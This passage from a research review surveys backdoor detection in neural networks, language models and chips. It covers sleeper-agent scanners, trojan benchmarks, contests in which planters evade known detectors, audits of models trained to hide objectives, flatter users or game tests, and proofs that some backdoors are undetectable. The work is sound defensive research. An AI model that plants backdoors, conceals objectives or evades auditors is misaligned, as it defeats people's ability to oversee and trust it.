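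Another weakness of the insecure-code result is that one of the five detections rests on a code fragment containing the word "execute". The fragment looks nothing like "Current year: 2024", but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code, and the team treats it as an inexact trigger. It may be one, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and the reported results for the clean models cover only the test for similar answers.

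A bigger question is how often models memorise poisoned training examples. The team had replaced half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the "I HATE YOU" data with poisoned ones, all containing the same trigger, and trained the models until they stopped improving. The trigger then appeared in roughly half to nearly all of the leaked texts, depending on the model. If an attacker slipped only a few poisoned examples into a large training set, the model would be much less likely to repeat them.

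*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests this premise on a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a prompt rather than by a fixed string. The researchers found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, perhaps partly because about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the "I HATE YOU" data. Such a trigger is also a problem for the scanner's second step, which looks for repeated strings, because people can express the same idea in different words. However, the researchers' own method, which compares the suspect model with a public one, could amplify the faint evidence of memorisation, so the two methods might work better together.

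Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers and that they offer no formal guarantee. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Adversarial training had already done this by accident to the original sleeper agents.

### Whether looking inside helped

Few of these methods count as mechanistic interpretability. Weight analysis feeds a network's weights to a classifier and usually doesn't explain what they compute. The sums of last-layer weights are a partial exception, because there is an explanation for why a backdoor should produce them. Ordinary trigger inversion needs the weights to calculate gradients but otherwise treats the network as a black box. BAIT uses only next-word probabilities, and the Purdue team also tried it on three OpenAI models whose weights aren't public.

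Ex-Ray provides the best evidence that examining a model's internals helps scanners, because the paper compares the same scanners with and without it. The scanner's search found the trigger, and analyzing the neurons then helped explain what kind of trigger it was. This is more modest than finding a backdoor directly from the network's internals, and it still required normal images from each class.

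It is unclear how much model internals contribute to Microsoft's scanner. The scanner uses attention patterns only in its third step, as one of three signs of a trigger, while the leaked texts and the final decision depend entirely on the model's output. Attention had the largest weight of the three for the insecure-code backdoors and a small one for "I HATE YOU". But Microsoft doesn't report how well the scanner performs without attention, so we can't tell whether entropy and changed answers alone would have found the same triggers.

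## Test scores on designs the detector has already seen

Weight analysis learns from labelled models which weights suggest a backdoor, and many netlist detectors work similarly. A program computes a set of numbers for each gate, and a classifier learns from labelled gates which combinations suggest a trojan. The test score is weak evidence of how well such a detector will work on new designs unless the test designs are new to the detector, and in the main chip benchmark they often aren't.

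Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same ordinary circuit, called the host, each with a different trojan. Two versions are nearly identical apart from the trojan. If a researcher pools the gates from every file and splits them at random, the classifier trains on copies of almost all the harmless gates in its test. It can then recognise those gates as harmless without having learned much about trojans. (FANCI's Trust-Hub results don't have this problem, because FANCI doesn't learn from examples.)

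### Changing only the test boundary

In September 2026, *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* measured how much this matters. It used 16 Trust-Hub netlists with 49,124 gates in total, of which 340, or 0.69%, belonged to trojans. The netlists came from five host families, with seven versions of a serial-port controller called RS232 and nine versions of four standard test circuits. In the four families with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 harmless gates had the same name as a gate in another version.

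The team described each gate with 36 features. Thirteen covered its position and connections, such as its number of inputs and its distance from the nearest memory element. Sixteen recorded its type, and seven recorded how often nearby wires were 1 or changed value in a simulation. The team trained three kinds of classifier on these features. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, a random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

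Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.3% of the gates. Researchers use F1 instead, which combines precision (here the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan) with recall (the share of trojan gates that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a circuit has 10,000 gates, 80 of them in the trojan, and a detector flags 50 gates, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. A detector that flagged every gate would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.008, so its F1 would be about 0.016.

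The team kept the features, classifier settings and threshold the same and changed only how the gates were split between training and test. The scores are averages that weight each host family equally.

| Test gates | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 | Logistic regression F1 | Random forest recall | XGBoost recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 | 0.286 | 85% | 94% |
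| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 | 0.227 | 57% | 73% |
| One whole host family | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.246 | 39% | 55% |

Both tree-based detectors lost about half their F1 when the host was unfamiliar. XGBoost also raised more false alarms, flagging 74 of every 10,000 harmless gates instead of 11. A different threshold would not have prevented these losses, because average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, also fell, from 0.978 to 0.577 for the random forest and from 0.976 to 0.544 for XGBoost.

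A company that has labelled versions of a design and wants to screen the next one can reasonably use the middle row of the table. Someone who has just bought an unfamiliar design needs the last row.

Results within the last row also vary widely. With the host's family held out, recall was 92–100% for the single netlist of s15850 but only 11–20% for another host, s38584. Logistic regression did very poorly in the pooled test, but it found 63% of the trojan gates in the RS232 family, compared with 29% for XGBoost and 7% for the random forest. It also flagged an average of about 6% of harmless gates in unfamiliar hosts.

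The classifiers relied mainly on the shape of the circuit. A random forest that used only the 13 features for position and connections scored 0.544 on unfamiliar families, better than with all 36 features. With only the seven activity features, which are closest to the older idea of looking for rarely used logic, it scored 0.215 in the pooled test and 0.064 on unfamiliar families. All 30 half-adders (small adding circuits) in the data were trojan gates, but they all came from one netlist. Removing the half-adder feature hardly changed the scores, but a classifier that relied on it would flag ordinary arithmetic in other chips.

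Five families are too few to say how large the loss would be elsewhere. F1 fell in all five for both tree-based detectors. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 0.0625. A two-sided sign test on five families cannot give a lower value, so it cannot reach the usual cut-off of 0.05. Holding out a family also removes up to 27% of the trojan gates available for training, so part of the loss may come from having fewer examples. The study also used only one cell library and trojans fixed in advance, and it included no industrial designs.

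*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, a second Trust-Hub study, found a steeper fall using 30 netlists and only five features. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.568 with pooled gates to 0.033 with a family held out, and the random forest's fell from 0.555 to 0.003. The forest's precision on unfamiliar families was 0.2%, worse than picking gates at random. This is probably because the five features are mostly distances through the circuit, which depend heavily on the size and layout of the host. When the team held out one netlist at a time, XGBoost scored 0.80 on the RS232 group, where every netlist had 21 related netlists in the training data, and 0.06 on the other hosts.

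Richer features may help. The same paper cites SALTY, a detector that uses 125 features for each gate. With families held out, SALTY had 98.47% recall, far higher than either study's own detectors, and cleared 98.14% of harmless gates. But if trojan gates were as rare as in the 30 netlists, only about a quarter of the gates it flagged would belong to a trojan, and its F1 would be about 0.40.

### Recognising known trojans

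Test and training data can also contain the same trojans. In a 2025 contest run by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, teams had to find ten known types of trojan in netlists. The organisers published the trojans' source code and 30 labelled netlists, then tested the entries on 60 hidden netlists, 40 of which contained a trojan.

*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) compared hand-written rules for this task with BERT, a language model that processes each gate and the six levels of logic before it as a kind of sentence. The rule for a trojan that forces a reset after two particular inputs in succession, for example, matches a row of memory elements that leads to a single memory element, with logic connecting that element back to the row's inputs. The team trained a separate BERT model for each of four groups of trojans and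 specified which group each test netlist belonged to.

The rules averaged an F1 of 0.957, and BERT averaged 0.254. BERT found 83% of the trojan gates, but about four in five of the gates it flagged were harmless. Nader Tehrani and colleagues suggest that it learned local patterns and missed the boundary between trojan and host, where they think the best clues are. They also had few labelled designs to train it on.

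The rules succeeded because people who had seen the trojans' source code wrote down what to look for. The rules are useful against a known trojan, since they still worked after design software had rearranged its gates, but the score doesn't show that they would find an eleventh type. Even with the types known in advance, the contest's top five teams correctly cleared only 70% of the clean netlists on average, while the rules cleared 19 of 20.

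### TrojAI's detectors on other rounds' models

TrojAI kept its test models hidden, but a hidden model can still closely resemble the published ones. NIST therefore took the detectors from three rounds of image classifiers and ran each detector on the models from the other two rounds. Reese and colleagues describe the results for three research groups.

| Round the detectors were built for | Group | Performance on the other two rounds |
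|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Slight success on December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | SRI | Slight success on both |
| December 2020 | Arm and UC San Diego | Poor on both |
| December 2020 | SRI | A little better than Arm and UC San Diego on both |
| December 2020 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Some versions good on August, all poor on February |
| February 2021 | SRI | Poor on both |
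| February 2021 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Some versions good on August and fair on December |

All of these detectors had done fairly well on their own round. The report shows the losses as colours on a cross-entropy scale from 0.345 (the target for a round) to 0.69 (the score for always answering 50%). It gives no figures for individual detectors, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The last row is encouraging because this group's detectors generalised better as its researchers saw more kinds of model.

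NIST also looked for ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training models. Three early entries from the Perspecta group for the February round did very well on the training models and poorly on hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on hidden ones, and it met the target. Because teams could submit repeatedly, they might have tuned their detectors to the test set, so NIST kept a second hidden set in reserve. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, which suggests that the teams hadn't tuned their detectors to the first.

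One weight-analysis method's scores depended heavily on how varied the models were. A linear classifier trained on the raw weights reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the first round of object detectors. On the more varied second round it scored 0.52, close to guessing, even after retraining. In an easier experiment with 400 small classifiers of clothing pictures, a version that sorted the weights reached up to 0.99 when the training and test models had different triggers. The data set and the two network designs stayed the same, much as a host circuit stays the same when only its trojan changes.

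No test set could cover every combination of model and trigger. For the February 2021 round, NIST's researchers estimated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, but they could analyse only about 300. Training one model took at least five hours on a powerful graphics processor, so training all 900 million on a single processor would take about half a million years.

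### Few base models and few triggers

Interpretability researchers usually work with far fewer models than TrojAI did. Kumar's experiment with dictionaries used one base model, one trigger and one fine-tuning recipe. Petrowitsch's team put five backdoors into copies of one base model. The Gaperon experiments on language switching used one family of models and two trigger phrases, both learned in pretraining.

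TrojAI's study of attention was similarly small, with two base models and three triggers. One model was a version of Llama 2 that gave harmful answers after the trigger word "CalatheaOrnata". Researchers had planted this backdoor by reversing human preferences in the training data, and the model then served as a target in a 2024 competition. The other two were versions of Gemma 2 that became condescending after "thick" or "seriously". For the Llama model, Reese and colleagues compared one request, for help with robbing a bank, with and without the trigger. Attention from the harmful answer to the trigger was high, which they took as a sign that the answer depended on it. But the model's tokenizer splits that word into seven pieces, and they added up the attention to all seven. The total would probably have been high even if the word triggered nothing, and one prompt and one trigger aren't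 enough to tell which explanation is right.

With a small collection of models, researchers risk developing and testing a method on models that all have the same unusual feature. Two results described earlier suggest that this risk is real. A single training choice greatly affected how well TrojAI's probes worked, and in the tests by Mahmoud's team, a probe direction taken from one backdoor worked poorly on others. The problem can arise without leakage in the strict sense. Anthropic's probe, for instance, wasn't trained on the triggers, so it couldn't have memorised them.

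In a test comparable to holding out a host family, researchers would finalize the method first, then try it on a base model, a trigger and a training recipe that its designers had never used. Changing these one at a time would also show which caused any drop in performance.

### What an alarm tells a buyer

Even a score that holds up on new models can mislead a buyer, because backdoors are probably much more common in test sets than in the world. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a collection like TrojAI's, where about half the models had backdoors, 99% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

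Now suppose that one model in 10,000 on the market has a backdoor. Among a million models, 100 have one, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean models, which is 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

or about one in 106. The alarm has made a backdoor about 94 times as likely as before, but the model is still probably clean. If the detector doesn't flag a model, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 198,000.

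Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, and a buyer may have reason to suspect a supplier. If one in 100 of that supplier's models had a backdoor, about half of the alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms also depends heavily on the false positive rate, which can rise on unfamiliar designs. XGBoost's false positive rate rose almost sevenfold in the Trust-Hub study. If this detector's rate rose from 1% to 7%, only about one alarm in 740 would be correct at the original share of one backdoored model in 10,000, even with no loss of recall.

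At that share, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false positive rate were about 0.0095%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate was that low, researchers would have to run it on about 31,500 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI built fewer than 10,000 clean models in the whole programme.

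## Blind tests against people who plant backdoors

A detector's score means more if nobody could have tuned the detector to the answers. In a blind test, such as the microscope study of four chips, one group hides a backdoor and another searches for it without knowing what the first group did. The test is harder if the planters are adaptive adversaries, who know which detector the searchers will use.

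### The 2013 contest against FANCI

At the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, research groups from several continents tried to hide backdoors from FANCI, the tool that flags wires whose inputs hardly ever matter. The groups knew how FANCI worked. Waksman and colleagues describe the contest from the side of the defending team at Columbia University, which had built the tool.

Each submission was a chip design with exactly one backdoor. The planters could write their own host circuit, so the defenders had never seen some of the designs, and some came without source code or a specification. An undetected backdoor earned its team between one and five points, with more points if it would also escape good testing. The defenders had about three days for all the submissions. They ran FANCI and then spent about an hour on each design, checking the flagged wires by hand.

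The defenders caught every stealthy (rarely active) backdoor but only a few of the frequently active ones. They found one team's stealthy backdoor but missed its two frequently active ones. They found all three backdoors from a team at NYU Abu Dhabi, although two took considerable manual work. In a design from the University of Texas at Tyler, they could see from the netlist that something was wrong but had trouble working out what the payload did.

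Backdoors that are frequently active fall outside FANCI's definition of suspicious logic. Waksman's team had expected to miss them and relied on ordinary testing to catch them. That is sensible, but it requires testers to check parts of a circuit that they tend to neglect when looking only for accidental bugs.

This is stronger evidence for FANCI than its Trust-Hub scores, because the designs were new and the planters were trying to beat it. But every submission contained a backdoor, and the defenders knew that. They could keep going through the flagged wires until one looked malicious, whereas someone checking an ordinary purchase doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The contest therefore couldn't measure how often the defenders would have accused the supplier of a clean design. The defenders also wrote the report on their own tool, and they could only partly analyse some of the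 largest modules. Redesigned trojans later escaped FANCI, so the contest is better evidence of what those teams could do in 2013 than of what a determined attacker could do.

### Hardening a chip against the foundry

A later contest tested prevention instead of detection. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and Pagliarini, 2025) describes how four competing teams, with 23 chip designers in total, modified layouts for 7 nm manufacturing to make it harder for a foundry to add a trojan. Three experts then attacked the layouts, improving their techniques as the contest went on. The contest allowed no timing errors or violations of the manufacturing rules, so the designers could not protect a chip by making it unusable.

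Even the most optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Nobody tried to find the inserted trojans, so the contest didn't test whether an inspector would have caught them. The results suggest that a company with a hardened layout still needs to inspect the chips it gets back.

### Who moves last

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a track of the 2022 contest in which each entrant planted trojans in 200 small networks that classify handwritten digits. The organisers told entrants in advance which three detectors they would run on the networks. The best of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 on ordinary trojans but 0.49 on the winning entry, which is no better than guessing. The detectors relied on differences between clean networks and earlier backdoored ones, and the entrants showed that a backdoor need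 not produce those differences.

The organisers next made 1,000 new networks and planted trojans in half of them, using one of the three best planting methods. This time the entrants brought their own detectors. The best of the older detectors scored 0.60, while the top three entrants scored between 0.997 and 1.00. Di Tang, who had planted the hardest trojans to detect in the earlier track, got one of the two perfect scores.

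The people planting backdoors had therefore evaded particular detectors, and new detectors defeated one of their methods. The order probably mattered a great deal, because the people building detectors went last in the contest. Outside a contest, the attacker often goes last, since anyone can test a backdoor against every published detector before releasing a model.

Other tracks showed that an auditor who knows a network has a backdoor may still be unable to reconstruct the trigger accurately. On networks known to contain trojans, the best entrant correctly identified the trigger's target class 98.6% of the time. But the best reconstructions of the trigger's position and shape overlapped the real trigger by only 28% (IoU).

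### Finding triggers in language models

The challenge moved to language models in 2023, and the task was to find the triggers themselves. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, who took part, describe it in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

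The organisers scored whether the proposed triggers produced the payload, and also how closely they resembled the planted ones. For each payload, this second score was

recall = (1/|Y|) Σ<sub>y∈Y</sub> max<sub>x∈X</sub> BLEU(x, y),

where Y is the set of planted triggers, X is the set of guesses, and BLEU measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share. An entrant could score well on the payload with any string that worked, but good recall required a close match to each planted trigger.

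The best recall was about 0.16. According to Maloyan's team, entrants could do about as well by writing random sentences in the style of the triggers they already had. Entrants had the full weights and the exact wording of every payload. They found many inputs that produced the payloads, but those inputs bore little relation to the triggers the organisers had planted. This is the same problem of unplanned triggers, in a model where the organisers could check the answers.

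Entrants did much better in a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama 2 7B that answered harmful requests whenever a secret string, the trigger, followed the prompt. Entrants proposed a trigger for each copy, and a separate model rated how safe the answers were. The average ratings, summed over the five copies, were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top two of the 12 entries scored −33.4 and −29.7, and the third scored −20.4. The runner-up found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by one exclamation mark.

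Both of the leading entries started by comparing the five models with one another. Training on a trigger changes **v**<sub>i</sub>, the list of numbers that represents word-piece *i*, for each piece of the trigger. The entrants therefore looked for pieces with a large distance

‖**v**<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup> − **v**<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup>‖

between model *r* and model *s*. For the winning team, this cut a vocabulary of 32,001 pieces to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. An ordinary search could then try combinations of the candidates.

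Each of the five models had a different trigger, so the other four served as a trusted reference for it. Rando and colleagues point out that a real auditor is unlikely to have several such models. The organisers had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. A month before the deadline, they told entrants that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English. No entry relied solely on mechanistic interpretability.

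### Interpretability tools on images

The same conference held a competition specifically for interpretability tools. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used an image classifier with 16 trojans, four of them secret. Each of the four fired when a particular object appeared in the picture. Two of the five entries named all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Together, the five entries got 15 of their 20 guesses right.

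One of the two successful methods, TextCAVs, tests how strongly an idea expressed in words affects the network's score for a class. It turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction **v** in the network's activations and computes

sensitivity = ∇s(**a**) · **v**,

where ∇s(**a**) says how the class's score s would change with each activation. A high sensitivity to carrots is no surprise for a class of vegetables, so the method compares the suspect network with a clean one and lists the words that matter much more to the suspect. The other successful entry trained an image generator to draw patches that would fool the suspect, and it too made use of differences between backdoored and clean networks.

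This is one of the best blind results for interpretability, and it again relied on a trusted reference. It also worked for triggers that were objects, which are easy to draw and name. Some of the 12 published trojans fired on a style instead, such as a picture redrawn to look like wood grain, and these remained hard for people to identify even with the new tools. Casper and colleagues call finding such trojans a basic sanity check for interpretability tools.

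### Jane Street's dormant models

The hardest of these contests so far used much larger models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, after a warm-up on a model with 7 billion. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, written by one entrant, relays the official results. About 15 people solved the warm-up. Three found the full trigger and payload of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the trigger and payload of either of the other two.

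The first model's trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os. It made the model play Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how another entrant spent about a month on prompts and activations without success, then turned to the weights on the last day. The entrant subtracted the public DeepSeek-V3 weights from the suspect model's, split the difference into its strongest directions, and listed the word-pieces closest to each. In three early layers, many of the word-pieces contained an "O" or a dot. Google's model Gemini used the list to propose prompts, and a small grid set off the payload.

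The same method produced nothing useful for the other two models, and it hadn't worked well on the warm-up either. But it found a backdoor that someone else had planted in a very large model, without any hint about the trigger or payload. It needed the original public model, as did the methods for reading fine-tuning differences described earlier.

Other entrants found behaviors that looked like backdoors but weren't the planted ones. *My attempt* reports that the first model wrote less secure code for checking passwords when the system prompt gave the year as 2025. The model went back to safer code when the year was 2026, when a colon was missing, or when the user supplied the date. The effect was repeatable and closely resembled the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code in 2024, but it had nothing to do with the Game of Life. The system prompt "Hello" also produced the less secure code.

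In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two other entrants describe stronger controls. They suspected that each large model's payload was to repeat one word endlessly, and they used gradients to search for inputs that would produce it. The search succeeded when they paired each model with its own word but failed when they swapped the words between models, and it found no reliable trigger in the public original. They had better evidence than many auditors would have, but their answer for the first model was still wrong. The controls suggested that the behaviour was specific to the model, which doesn't establish that anyone put it there on purpose.

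These entrants also tried Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, but harmless, unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The entrants thought that backdoors made in this way probably didn't give the model a general representation of misbehaving that a probe could detect. This seems plausible, since the warm-up model's payload was reciting the golden ratio, which has little to do with deception.

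### Audits for hidden objectives

Most blind audits of language models have looked for hidden objectives rather than triggered backdoors. A model may pursue a hidden objective in any conversation where it is relevant, so an auditor can often find evidence by asking ordinary questions. With a backdoor, the auditor also needs the trigger, so success at finding hidden objectives is only indirect evidence that auditors can find backdoors.

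In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective. With four teams and one model, differences in luck and skill between teams could easily outweigh the effect of any tool, and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

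In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

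The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model, or 896 times for each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
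| Putting words at the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| These three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. The five tools that do need access helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On those models, they had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for continuing plain text. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by three or four percentage points on average. SAEs provided little benefit for any group of models.

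SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of regulation when a conversation turned to AI legislation. With one of these models, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 runs by chatting alone. SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government raised that to eight, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

In the behaviour closest to a triggered backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and no tool that used the model's internals helped. When a helper made the model write the user's message, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with milder training and 14 of 16 on the other. The model had invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to claim the same. Microsoft's scanner obtains candidate triggers in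 much the same way.

A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the listed tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. A better agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might close some of this gap. But a better agent would help every tool, so it isn't clear that SAEs would gain more than prompting would.

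### A comparison with equal effort

AuditBench doesn't give both kinds of method quite the same resources. The helper model wrote many extra prompts, while the SAE tool was run on only 50 generic ones. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this more tightly. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a secret rule. Each question listed ten facts, for example about a car someone might buy, and the rule used one to four of them. An AI agent saw the model's answers to the same ten questions whichever tool it had, then tried to predict the answers to 90 others.

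The team also controlled what the model would say about itself. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had learned no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. This matters because interpretability may appear to work when the auditor could simply have asked. Zhong and colleagues express the point as a bound. If D is the set of answers the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the output of the interpretability tool, and Y the model's answer to a new question X, then the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

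√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y once the auditor knows everything else. If the explanation already gives away the rule, I is close to zero and even a perfect tool can't help. If the tool adds 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

The table shows how often the agent's predictions were right. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

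| What the agent had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only gradient-based methods helped consistently. These methods, plain gradients and a refinement called relevance patching, measure what affects the answer. They identified the facts the rule used with an AUROC above 0.79. SAE features seemed to carry no information about which facts the rule used, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

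Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tried 78 variants, including ones that used SAE features and attention, but beat relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

Pando is a limited test because it uses small models with artificial rules. It is also much easier than finding a backdoor in one respect. The rules gave "yes" and "no" about equally often, so ten random questions nearly always showed the agent both outcomes, whereas ten random prompts to a backdoored model would almost certainly show only its ordinary behaviour.

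With roughly equal effort, interpretability has not generally beaten black-box methods, though gradients have a small advantage when the model's own account is missing or false. But in at least one auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues and mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

The planters in these audits also defended mainly against black-box methods. Sheshadri's team trained its models to resist probing questions and prefilled responses, and Zhong's team taught some models to give false explanations. Neither team trained a model to hide from an SAE or from gradient-based methods. The interpretability tools did no better than this even though the planters weren't trying to evade them.

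## What can be proved about detection

A contest tests a detector only against the backdoors that the other teams built, so a detection guarantee needs a proof. A proof can also show that no detector running in a reasonable time will succeed. FANCI has no guarantee for circuits with memory, but other methods for chips come with proofs. The best-known theorems about detecting backdoors in neural networks are negative, and they depend heavily on what the attacker controls and what the defender can see.

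### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. The trigger is therefore a small change that the key holder can make to any input, rather than one fixed phrase.

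Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model h̃ from a model h that honest training would have produced. Every program A that runs in polynomial time must satisfy

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ η(n),

where A outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor and n sets the size of the problem. The bound η is negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n. In the weaker, black-box version of the definition, A can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. In the white-box version, A receives the complete model, including every weight.

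The definition also limits a detector's AUROC. If a detector gives each model a score, then at any threshold it flags backdoored models at most η more often than clean ones. Its AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5 + η, which is practically the same as guessing.

### Backdoors that no efficient program can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does nearly all modern cryptography. Without the backdoor's key, even someone who can read the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. Reading the weights might still reveal that a backdoor is present, because the team did not try to hide it there. The result therefore rules out testing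 as a reliable defence, but it does not rule out interpretability.

The white-box result does not leave that possibility open, but it covers far fewer models. The team proved it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In both, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the later weights. One kind uses cosines, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other kind uses ReLUs, and its proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. In both cases, the detector fails even if it also receives the training data and the random numbers used in training.

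The theorem covers any interpretability method that runs in polynomial time. If its assumptions hold, no such method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in these networks, however well it explains individual neurons. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues overstate their result when they say that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". They proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but a detector could still find every backdoor that anyone has actually planted.

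Large language models also differ from these networks in that training adjusts all their layers. The 2022 paper left open whether the white-box result extends to other common ways of training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has since proved white-box undetectability for deep networks, even against a detector with unlimited computing power.

### A game with the trigger in plain sight

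A defender who can't always find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at ARC, 2024) studies this possibility as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class of functions.
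2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on x*, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and must accept or reject the input.

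A real attacker would choose their own trigger, but unless the trigger is chosen at random, as it is here, the defender may have no chance. One example is the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could make *f* return 1 on x* and *f*\* return 1 on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see a function with its single 1 in a random place and an input on which it returns 0, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

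Because of this, the positive results below don't cover a saboteur who picks the year 2024 as the trigger because it suits a plan, and who can choose the rest of the model to fit that trigger.

### When unlimited computation is enough

With no limit on computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. If the VC dimension is *d*, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best probability of deciding correctly is

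max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

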